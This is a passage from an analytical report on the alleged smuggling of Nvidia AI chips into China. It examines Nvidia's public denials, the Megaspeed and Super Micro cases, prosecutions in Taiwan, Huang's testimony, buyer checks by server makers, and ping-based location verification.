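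Sampling data centres is also a weak way to rule out smuggling. Suppose chips had gone missing from 10 of 200 sites and Nvidia visited 20 sites at random. Nvidia would miss all 10 about a third of the time. The chance of missing them is higher if inspectors see only the sites that buyers choose to show them, or if they look at what is installed without comparing it with what the supplier shipped.

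Nvidia responded more carefully in December 2025, after The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was using smuggled chips. The report said smugglers set up data centres abroad to pass inspection, then took them apart and sent the hardware to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no proof of such "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them. It called the idea far-fetched but said it would pursue any tip. This reply does not rule out the smuggling, and outsiders cannot check what Nvidia had seen or been told without access to its files.

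On 23 March 2026, days after prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, Senator Warren and her Republican colleague Jim Banks wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They asked him to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials who were deciding on export licences for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). On 1 June Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Brooke Seawell, who chairs the board's audit committee. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, she asked whether the audit committee had reviewed compliance since the Super Micro indictment, whether it had brought in outside auditors, and what records it had seen to support the claim of "no evidence".

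In October 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson said that "government and media have found insignificant diversion". Whether that is true depends on what the diversion is compared with. Nvidia's total sales are so large that even several hundred thousand smuggled chips would be a small share of them. The same number could be a large part of China's supply of the best processors, because China has few lawful ways to get them. The three largest US cases involve about $970 million of alleged shipments and attempted shipments over several years, which is more than Nvidia earned from lawful H200 sales to China in the quarter to July 2026.

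Huang had offered another reason not to worry in July 2025, when he told a CNN interviewer that the Chinese military would not build on American technology because it could not rely on getting it. In December 2026 he told House members that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips and would defer to the government on the question.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and grew into Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese group Alibaba. Renting chips to Chinese companies appeared to be legal at the time, so the damaging suspicion was that some of the hardware had gone to China.

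US authorities opened an investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month. These dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarized in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Huang later testified he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. By his own account, he knew the government was investigating one of his large customers when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

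Huang told senators that Nvidia had tried to check the shipments but that Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. He said Nvidia eventually suspected Megaspeed of withholding some of the boxes, The Korea Times reported. Teter then stopped the sales. The blocked inspections are a good reason for that decision, but the government's request for records had arrived only a month earlier and would have worried any general counsel. Public information is too limited to tell which mattered more.

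It is also unclear how complete the halt was. The trade records behind the $4.6 billion figure run to January 2026, seven months after the listing, but the total does not show whether any of the equipment arrived after June 2025. Most of the equipment came through a server maker. Nvidia can stop its own sales at once, but a server maker may still have chips it bought earlier.

Huang's interview of 20 November 2025 came five months after the listing. Nvidia may have believed that it had found no diversion, since a refused inspection doesn't show where the chips are. The claim to have chased down "every single concern" is much harder to defend, because somebody at Nvidia knew that Megaspeed had not let inspectors look in all the boxes, and the company had thought this serious enough to stop selling.

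Nvidia also changed its account of what it had checked. In 2025 it first said that all the hardware Megaspeed had bought was where it should be. After Bloomberg asked about discrepancies in the size of Megaspeed's data centres, Nvidia conceded that it had identified "substantially" all of the products. If 1 percent of the $4.6 billion of equipment were unaccounted for, the missing products would be worth $46 million.

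The company returned to the stronger claim in October 2026, after the New York Times reported that US authorities were investigating a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, on suspicion of passing information to China. "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," Jensen Huang said. He thought the US government had done so as well, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ties to company under spying probe were*. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Defends Meetings With Woman US Intelligence Reportedly Identified* reported that Nvidia also said the earlier smuggling allegations "were thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Jensen Huang's statement literally covers only the chips that Megaspeed had deployed, so it could be true even if chips in unopened boxes were missing, though most listeners would have understood him to mean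 that Nvidia had accounted for every chip.

By then the Justice Department had taken the lead in a criminal investigation. On 17 November the two departments took the unusual step of commenting on it publicly, saying they would use the full extent of the law against Megaspeed for any crime that may have occurred.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American technology, on 23 November 2026. Its default is to refuse these licences. It listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time, including a Singaporean unit of Alibaba. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. That is a low standard, and the government has neither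 published evidence that Megaspeed smuggled anything nor charged it with a crime. Alibaba called its unit's listing a mistake. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Reuters' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left company in August 2025*.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that the listing would do almost nothing to keep Nvidia's processors from Megaspeed, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and the department had left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware disagreed in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The listing goes somewhat further than the November 2026 controls, which require a licence for the region, because Megaspeed can now expect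 to be refused one.

Critics inside the government complained mostly about the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted the company on the list for months, and Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said the Commerce Department needed to explain itself. The delay may have had little to do with Nvidia, because Commerce had not added any company to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and had also held off on listing DeepSeek. Even so, Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the investigation of its customer.

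Jensen Huang testified that he had an affair with Alice Huang from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*. She led Megaspeed for part of that time, while the government was investigating it. He did not tell Nvidia's board or the government about the affair. US officials also suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but no court has made such a finding, and China calls the accusation groundless. The conflict of interest created by the affair matters more for export compliance than that suspicion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed during the affair, which suggests that the relationship did not protect Megaspeed, at least in that decision.

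### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after two weeks of news reports about his affairs, one of them with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, took over in the interim. The board chairman, Harvey Jones, said that Nvidia would not rehire Huang because his behaviour did not fit its code of conduct. Export compliance was not the stated reason, so the resignation is not evidence that the board had found fault with Nvidia's compliance.

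Eleven days later the board unanimously brought Jensen Huang back as CEO. The board said people at "senior levels" of the US government had assured it that his return posed no risk to national security, according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* (2026) reported that President Trump had publicly campaigned for Huang's return and had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly". Trump has acknowledged that a falling stock market was part of the reason. The Commerce Department published its blacklisting of Megaspeed hours after the board's announcement.

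The Trump administration is responsible for investigating Nvidia's customers, and perhaps Nvidia itself, but Trump wanted Huang back as the company's chief executive partly to steady share prices. A large enough seller may therefore be less likely to be punished than the law suggests. Huang told senators that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Trump's Florida estate. Neither payment proves that he received anything in return.

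According to Engadget, reports emerged during the Senate hearing that Lutnick may have intervened to hold back investigations into smuggled Nvidia chips. The allegation is unproven. Lutnick said he would testify on 17 December, and the committee authorized a subpoena in case he did not appear.

Nvidia's board is continuing its own investigation of Huang and has set up a committee to oversee national security policy and export compliance. TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını* reports that Nvidia has created posts for a senior compliance executive and a vice president for global intelligence, and that its head of security will now report directly to Huang. Nvidia also announced new technical safeguards on 30 November, the day before Huang testified.

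### Testimony by Huang and his general counsel

Huang first acknowledged smuggling under oath on 1 December, in a closed interview of more than eleven hours with the leaders of two House committees. He said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. They asked him several times whether he stood by his earlier claim that diversion did not exist, and he would not answer. The committees had not released a transcript by the time of the Senate hearing, so this account comes from lawmakers who were already critical of him.

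Teter testified to the same committees the next day. He said he was not in charge of export compliance, although lawmakers had understood from Jensen Huang that he was. He also said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, which she did not get. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that Jensen Huang had not mentioned the request the day before, KIOS reported. Jensen Huang may simply not have been asked about it. The disagreement over who was in charge of compliance is more serious. Teter made the most important compliance decision in the Megaspeed case, but it is unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for the rest.

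At the public hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, but he insisted that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any. He also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending them there.

Huang's account of Megaspeed changed several times within five weeks. In October, Nvidia had counted every chip in Megaspeed's deployments. On 1 December, Huang said that "to the best of my knowledge" Megaspeed had not diverted any. He also told House members that he did not know how many chips it had bought, what checks Nvidia had carried out or why the sales had stopped. Two days later, he told the Senate about the blocked inspections and Teter's decision, and said that Nvidia was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips.

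Huang said he had learned the details of Teter's decision only that week. This could be true, since a chief executive preparing for a public hearing might well ask his staff to fill the gaps that an earlier interview had exposed. If so, when he vouched for Megaspeed in October, he did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to it 16 months earlier. Dan Traficonte, who studies US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that he found Huang's House testimony "very careful" but not disingenuous.

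Senator Warren read Huang's November 2025 statement back to him and asked whether smugglers had been diverting chips when he made it. He answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was doing so. His answer addressed one customer, while the original statement had been about data centres around the world. When asked whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true, he replied, "I made statements that were truthful."

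### Nvidia's defence

Several facts favour Nvidia. Prosecutors have not charged it in any of the smuggling cases. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted the company, and it says its checks on other buyers helped lead to prosecutions. The administration has presented no proof against Megaspeed, so Huang's statements about that customer may turn out to be correct. Trump has also said that, according to Attorney General Todd Blanche, the government has no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

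Huang said the smuggling that did occur takes place among "our customers' customers' customer", which fits much of what prosecutors allege. The New York Times' *Blanche Downplays Questions Over Nvidia as Company’s Customers Come Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Justice Department investigators have gathered evidence of other firms diverting Nvidia's chips. Traficonte said a sophisticated buyer could get away with smuggling even if Nvidia tracked its chips as well as it could. Huang also argued that no single company can stop the trade and that industry and government have to work on it together.

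This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the earlier denials. If the supply chain is too complicated for Nvidia to follow, the company had no basis for saying in 2025 that there was no diversion. The explanation also fits Megaspeed less well than it fits an anonymous reseller. Server makers may have handled most of the sales, but Nvidia knew Megaspeed, inspected its equipment and could stop supplying it.

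Nvidia's denial of knowing sales covers less than the export rules do. Huang told both chambers that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would ..." them. The rules also cover sales made with the awareness that diversion is highly probable. If Nvidia had sold chips with that awareness, but without believing that the buyer was diverting them or would do so, it would have broken the law and Huang's statement would still be true. No public evidence shows that Nvidia did this. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed once its suspicions were strong enough, but it has not explained when they began.

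The lack of charges against Nvidia is also only moderately reassuring. Large export cases take years, and Nvidia faces inquiries by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission into matters that include alleged smuggling. When Warren asked Huang whether any federal official had questioned him about chip smuggling, he said, "Not that I recall". Blanche's assurance about Huang is weaker if investigators have not yet interviewed him.

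### Nvidia's motives

Huang has been open about wanting the Chinese market. In October 2025 he told an investor conference that export policy had cut Nvidia's share of that market from 95 percent to zero. He called this a mistake and said he would "hold out hope" for a change. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Warren's accusation that Huang lied repeatedly to justify his chip sales to China.

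The timing fits her theory. Huang played down smuggling to Sullivan while the Biden administration was drafting new limits. He played it down again in May 2025, shortly after the Trump administration dropped them. The denials of November 2025 came less than three weeks before Trump agreed to H200 sales. But reporters tend to ask about smuggling when export policy is in the news, so most of Nvidia's answers would come close to policy decisions whatever its motive.

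Legal caution could have produced many of the same statements, because a company that publicly admits it knows of diversion makes it easier for a prosecutor to prove knowledge later. Nvidia would have that motive even if it had no lawful sales to protect. But legal caution explains silence and careful wording better than it explains Huang's boldest claims, since a cautious lawyer would have advised him not to say that Nvidia had counted every chip. Those claims make more sense if he was trying to persuade officials and investors, or if he was confident because he had not asked his own compliance staff.

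The most generous explanation is that Nvidia's leaders did not know about the smuggling, and there is some support for it. Huang says he learned of the decision to stop selling to Megaspeed only "sometime later", and his general counsel denies having been in charge of compliance. But press reports and court cases had been public for more than a year when Huang changed his position. By December 2026, he was under oath before senators who could compare his answers with Teter's. This made a false denial far more dangerous to him, while an admission could still endanger Nvidia's lawful sales. The timing suggests that he could have acknowledged the smuggling earlier.

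Nvidia's internal documents could resolve more of these questions than further testimony. They would show what compliance staff wrote when Megaspeed blocked the inspections, who received it, and what Huang's advisers told him before his November 2025 interview. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, has demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Huang has already admitted deleting messages between himself and Trump.

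## Server makers and the checks between factory and data centre

Nvidia relies on server makers to know who buys its chips. In July 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson said the company sells mainly to "well-known partners" who help it comply with export rules, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Criminal cases in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore now show much about how the checks on buyers work. In two of them, prosecutors accuse the seller's own staff of helping the buyer pass those checks.

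### What a server maker can check

The simplest check is an end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the servers, where and for what. It costs the seller almost nothing and makes a lying buyer easier to prosecute. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over such declarations. One allegedly claimed that the user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Because buyers can lie in these statements, the seller also needs independent evidence.

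Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have described a stricter procedure for Nvidia's most advanced chips. Nvidia must first approve the buyer for a "white list". Nvidia and Super Micro then review the buyer's statement, and the buyer may not resell the servers. Larger orders also require a site visit, and Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* puts the threshold at eight servers.

A visit before the sale can show whether the building has enough space, cooling and electricity for the servers. After delivery, inspectors can count the machines and compare their serial numbers with the seller's shipping list. Because labels can be moved to other machines, inspectors learn more if they switch on a sample of the servers and read the serial numbers from the electronics.

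Warranty and support records are another source of evidence. A repair request from Shanghai for a server sold to a customer in Bangkok would be a warning sign, and so can a complete lack of requests. If 2 percent of servers needed a repair each year, a customer with 2,000 of them should make about 40 claims a year. A customer that makes none may be doing its own repairs, or it may no longer have the servers. Nvidia told Gerut that it gives diverted systems no service or support. This policy makes the systems less useful to smugglers' customers, but it also removes their reason to contact Nvidia and reveal where the servers are.

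### The Super Micro prosecution

US prosecutors charged three people on 19 March 2026 with conspiring to divert Super Micro's servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder of the company, a board member and its senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

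According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer, which allegedly had them repackaged and shipped to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

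Super Micro's compliance staff had noticed the customer well before then. Most of the dates in the table come from *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, a Bloomberg report in The Star that draws on the indictment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Quarter to June 2024 | The buyer brings in nearly $100 million of revenue |
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits the buyer and pauses shipments |
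| April 2025 | Compliance staff pause shipments again but soon lift the hold |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million of servers allegedly go to China |
| August 2025 | Super Micro inspects the buyer's warehouses; days later BIS asks it to hold all shipments |
| December 2025 | The Commerce Department inspects the stored servers |
| 8 October 2026 | Sun pleads guilty |

Fortune (2026) quoted a comment that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. That is fair about the smuggling itself, but the staff did identify the right customer and twice stopped its deliveries. They seem to have lacked the authority to maintain the holds. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes the indictment, which alleges that Liaw and Chang then worked to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly"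 auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had room for its purchases. The buyer also allegedly paid for one auditor's entertainment during the August 2025 visit.

At that inspection, the auditors saw thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say the defendants reused some of the replicas for the Commerce Department's inspection in December. The buyer had time to prepare the equipment before both visits. An unannounced visit, or one where inspectors chose which machines to turn on, would have been much harder to pass.

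The buyer's orders grew suddenly in spring 2025, reaching $510 million in about three weeks, five times the quarterly revenue that had preceded the first audit. The growth could have been innocent, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in mid-May and a lawful Thai buyer also had a reason to stock up. Super Micro nevertheless lifted its second hold just as these unusually large orders were going out.

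Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He has an agreement with prosecutors, but Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that any terms on cooperation are undisclosed. His plea makes it much more likely that prosecutors' account of the scheme is broadly right. It doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

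### Super Micro's account of what it knew

Super Micro presents itself as a victim. In a letter published after the indictment, chief executive Charles Liang wrote that the accused had deceived federal authorities and the company's compliance team (Supermicro, 2026). The company cut ties with all three, and its independent directors opened an investigation with help from an outside law firm and forensic accountants. In August 2026, after an independent review, Super Micro said that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was part of senior management until March.

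The company had already been through a similar review after the auditor EY raised alerts about possible shipments to Russia. In 2024, a special committee of its board concluded that the company appeared to have a reasonable export compliance programme, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. The case shows that a board can learn little from a programme's design if senior salespeople can get a hold lifted.

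*Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a shareholder sued Super Micro's directors and officers in October 2026 for allegedly enabling the scheme and misleading investors. ServerNews' *Акционеры подали иск против Supermicro* reports a further claim that an executive who left in April 2026 must have known where the servers were going. Super Micro says she left by choice and denies that she had a role in allocating the chips. No court has ruled on these claims.

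### OBON's orders and the electricity they needed

The indictment refers to the buyer only as "Company-1". Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON, a little-known company in Bangkok, and said the Chinese group Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities had not publicly accused either company when Bloomberg published this in May 2026. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment.

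Nvidia knew of OBON. OBON said it had created Siam AI, Thailand's national cloud company, which became the country's first official Nvidia cloud partner and hosted Jensen Huang at an event in December 2024. Siam AI's chief executive, who had previously run OBON, told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI, and that Siam AI had nothing to do with any smuggling.

US officials think Nvidia should have spotted a problem with OBON's purchases. They say OBON did not have the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity that so many servers would need, according to Engadget. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres operating, so a project of that size would have been big news. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and added that start-ups can use Nvidia servers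 to raise money and secure data-centre space.

A rough calculation helps test both positions. In the smuggling group's failed order of October 2023, 750 servers cost $170 million, or about $227,000 each. The calculation assumes that an eight-chip server of that generation draws 10 kilowatts at full load, and that cooling and other equipment add 30 percent. OBON also bought newer, more expensive models, so the second column assumes that each server costs $450,000 and draws 14 kilowatts.

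| Purchases | Power needed, older servers | Power needed, newer servers |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (quarter to June 2024) | 6 MW | 4 MW |
| $510 million (late April to mid-May 2025) | 29 MW | 21 MW |
| $2.5 billion (2024 and 2025) | 143 MW | 101 MW |

The officials' figure therefore looks about right or, if anything, a little low. The result depends on the assumed prices, but even if each server cost $600,000 and drew 14 kilowatts, $2.5 billion of equipment would need about 76 megawatts.

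Nvidia's point about the early orders is reasonable. OBON had announced a small data centre in Bangkok, and a site like that might have handled the 4 to 6 megawatts OBON needed in mid-2024. A buyer may also order hardware before its building is ready. Such a plan becomes less believable as the orders grow, because servers lose value while they sit in boxes. If their value falls evenly to zero over five years, $2.5 billion of unused servers costs the owner about $42 million a month. A real start-up with that much money at stake would have power contracts and a building under construction, and could show the seller evidence of both.

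A growth plan could acceptably explain a red flag if somebody verified the plan before shipping. The false leases suggest that Super Micro, like the officials, was asking about data centre capacity, since otherwise there would have been little need to fake it. A call to the landlord or the electricity company might have shown whether the capacity existed. Nvidia would have found this harder to notice because the orders went to Super Micro.

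OBON could also have been buying for other companies, in which case it would not have needed the power itself. A person familiar with Siam AI told Bloomberg that OBON was one of Siam AI's server suppliers. But prosecutors say the paperwork presented the buyer as the end user, so this defence would mean admitting that the paperwork was wrong.

### The Taiwanese cases

The question of electricity came up again in Taiwan, where prosecutors say a buyer got through the white list, the statement and the site visit. The case involves 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips, 74 of which reached China. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and two employees of Super Micro's subsidiary. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number of defendants at eight, while ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026)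 puts it at nine.

Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to inspect the proposed data centre on 10 September 2025. Prosecutors say the space the buyer had rented could not support 130 such servers, which would need about 2.4 megawatts on the assumptions above. According to 聯合新聞網's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, the buyer had used a price quotation instead of a lease. The Nvidia manager allegedly knew this, hid it from Nvidia's own reviewers and urged the company to speed up the sale before the review was complete. Prosecutors also accuse him of concealing that the buyer was short of money and that the payments came from a company in mainland China.

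On this account, insiders helped at several stages. One Super Micro employee allegedly told the buyer what the review would involve, so that the buyer could prepare the documents. A distributor advanced the purchase money, which kept reviewers from examining its source. Super Micro then approved the sale and delivered the servers in three batches in January and March 2026. Prosecutors say that a second Super Micro employee learned the servers were going to China and took a share of the profits instead of reporting it.

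A customs rule stopped the remaining 56 servers. Their declared destination was Japan, but Taiwan requires an export permit for strategic high-tech goods even when they are going to a friendly country. The permit application contained false information, and the authorities seized the shipment. Customs officials had no stake in the sale and did not need to know much about the buyer's data centre, so they could catch what the sellers had missed.

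The defendants have yet to stand trial. One of them, a project manager at the company that provided the space, denies any crime. He told the court that his firm was like a landlord and that customers in the industry often move their servers. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing as companies, and Super Micro says it is cooperating with the investigation.

Nvidia reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers in response to the growing number of investigations (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). The report appeared on 1 July, about six weeks after Taiwanese investigators carried out their first searches. Nvidia's 2024 request for checks on customers in Southeast Asia had evidently not been enough. Stricter audits should make it harder for outsiders to deceive a server maker, but they will help less when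 the seller's own employees know what the auditors will look for.

Nvidia could do more to discourage smuggling by using its control over chip supply. When chips are scarce, it decides how many each server maker gets. If it cut the allocation of any server maker whose customers could not account for their servers, that company would lose sales within months, whereas a government fine might take years to arrive.

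### Dell and Aperia

Dell says it "stopped all sales and support to Aperia International in February 2025" because of concerns about unauthorized diversion. Aperia was a Singaporean firm and an official Nvidia cloud partner. Police in Singapore arrested its chief executive that month on charges of defrauding server suppliers. The executive has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

Dell has given only the month in which it dropped the customer, so it is unclear whether it acted before the arrest or because of it. If it acted first, its own checks may have worked. Dropping a customer is a much easier decision once the police have arrested its chief executive. Dell's explanation appeared in the press in November 2026, 21 months later, although Dell may have told the authorities privately long before.

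The decision also came too late for some of the hardware. Business Today's *How did Nvidia's restricted chips reach Shanghai?* relays Bloomberg's finding that 22 Dell servers sold to Aperia had ended up with Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, a company Alice Huang set up before she founded Megaspeed. The servers contained Nvidia's H800 chips, which the United States barred from China in 2023. Nobody has explained how they got there, and the report does not show that Huang arranged the transfer.

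Bloomberg traced them using documents submitted to Chinese authorities and checked the serial numbers with a person familiar with Dell's sale. This shows how useful ordinary sales records can be. A server maker has all its own serial numbers and could search for them in public filings and second-hand markets, and it would be more likely to succeed than a reporter who depends on a source. It has little reason to do so, because a match would mainly be evidence of its own past sale.

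Nvidia also said that Aperia was no longer an active customer at the time of the arrest, and removed the firm from its public list of cloud partners.

### Singapore's complaint about Super Micro

Singapore's investigators have had trouble getting information from sellers based abroad. In March 2025 the law minister, K Shanmugam, said that servers from Dell and Super Micro had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and that his government could not tell where they went next. Singapore asked the United States and Malaysia for help.

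On 12 November 2026, Singapore's home affairs ministry publicly complained that Super Micro had provided only "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had produced little, according to iTnews' *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* reports that the requests began in September 2025.

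The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* reported that prosecutors in Manhattan were looking into whether entities linked to Alice Huang had helped to smuggle Super Micro's products. Super Micro replied that it had voluntarily provided information and engaged with all of Singapore's requests to date, and that Megaspeed, which Singapore is also investigating, had never been its customer. This denial doesn't rule out that an entity linked to Huang bought the products through somebody else.

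The two accounts of Super Micro's cooperation don't necessarily conflict, because a company can answer every letter and still hand over few documents. Super Micro says it has "fully cooperated" with US and Taiwanese officials, but it described its cooperation with Singapore in weaker terms. The US and Taiwan have far more power over the company. Its headquarters are in California and it has facilities in Taiwan, while a reporter who visited its Singapore office found a rented room with eight chairs and one employee. Lawyers would probably advise a company in this position to be careful, since anything it gives Singapore could reach US prosecutors or shareholders who are suing it. That caution may be normal, but it leaves investigators in a transit country without the records that would show where the servers went.

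### What the company gains and what its employees gain

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese case say that the two Super Micro employees earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 for completing the orders, although they knew that the servers were going to China. The bonuses suggest that sales staff, at least, can gain from sales that break the law, although an Nvidia spokesperson said after the indictments that the company's employees have "every incentive" to help customers comply with it.

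A server maker that refuses an order can resell the servers and lose very little profit. But the salesperson who brought in the order may lose their entire bonus, because the replacement buyer could be a colleague's customer.

But the employee also risks prison, a criminal record and the end of a career. Suppose the employee would give up $2 million to avoid these outcomes. An $84,000 bonus is then worth the risk if the chance of conviction is below about 4 percent. Before 2026, there had been few prosecutions and none of an Nvidia employee, so a salesperson could easily have thought the chance was lower. The Taiwanese prosecutors' request for five-year sentences should change this calculation more than another corporate fine would.

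As a co-founder and director, Liaw presumably had interests closer to the company's than a salesperson on a bonus would. The US attorney, Jay Clayton, said the scheme's aim was "to drive sales and generate revenues", and that revenue went to Super Micro. At a 10 percent margin, $2.5 billion of servers would have earned it about $250 million before overheads. The affair later led to lawsuits and a collapse in the company's share price, so Super Micro may well have lost more than it gained, but the sales improved its reported results while they continued.

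It is therefore hard to treat the accused as employees who simply stole from their employer. US law also allows prosecutors to charge a company for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and its compliance holds would help its defence. But the company disclosed in May 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had sent it a second subpoena, after one in 2024.

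Server makers could bring the two sets of incentives closer together by withholding part of a bonus until the customer passes an inspection some months after delivery, and by preventing sales executives from lifting holds or choosing auditors. These changes would cost far less than a large fine, but they would have no effect on outside traders. In Taiwan, the traders allegedly made $21.2 million from 74 servers after paying for the goods, or about $287,000 per server. Profits that large leave plenty of money to tempt other employees.

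## Location verification and the opposition to requiring it

Buyers got past the server makers' checks with false leases, dummy machines and help from insiders. A check that relied on the chip's own hardware would be harder to fake. Location verification means any method of confirming, after sale, that a chip is where its buyer said it would be. This includes inspections and sworn statements, but the argument in Washington has mostly been about electronic checks, in which a chip answers a signal from a trusted computer. Nvidia resisted a law on location verification, and its trade association opposed it. Meanwhile, Nvidia built a tool that can do part of what the law's supporters want, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas customers to use it.

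### How a ping locates a chip

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to measure how long the reply takes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) how pings could check the location of AI chips. A regulator or vendor would set up trusted computers, called landmark servers, in or near the main data-centre hubs. Advanced chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers, so they can prove which chip is replying. A check would work like this:

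1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware.
3. The chip sends back the signature, and the server stops the clock.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a device holding that chip's key.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the same signing step, though GeoComply sells location checks and could gain from a mandate.

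Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. The signal has to travel out and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds:

maximum distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 km

A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much nearer, because cables rarely run straight, routers delay messages, and the chip needs time to sign the number. If signing takes 5 ms, it adds 500 km to the maximum distance. The server could subtract those 5 ms, but only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than expected.

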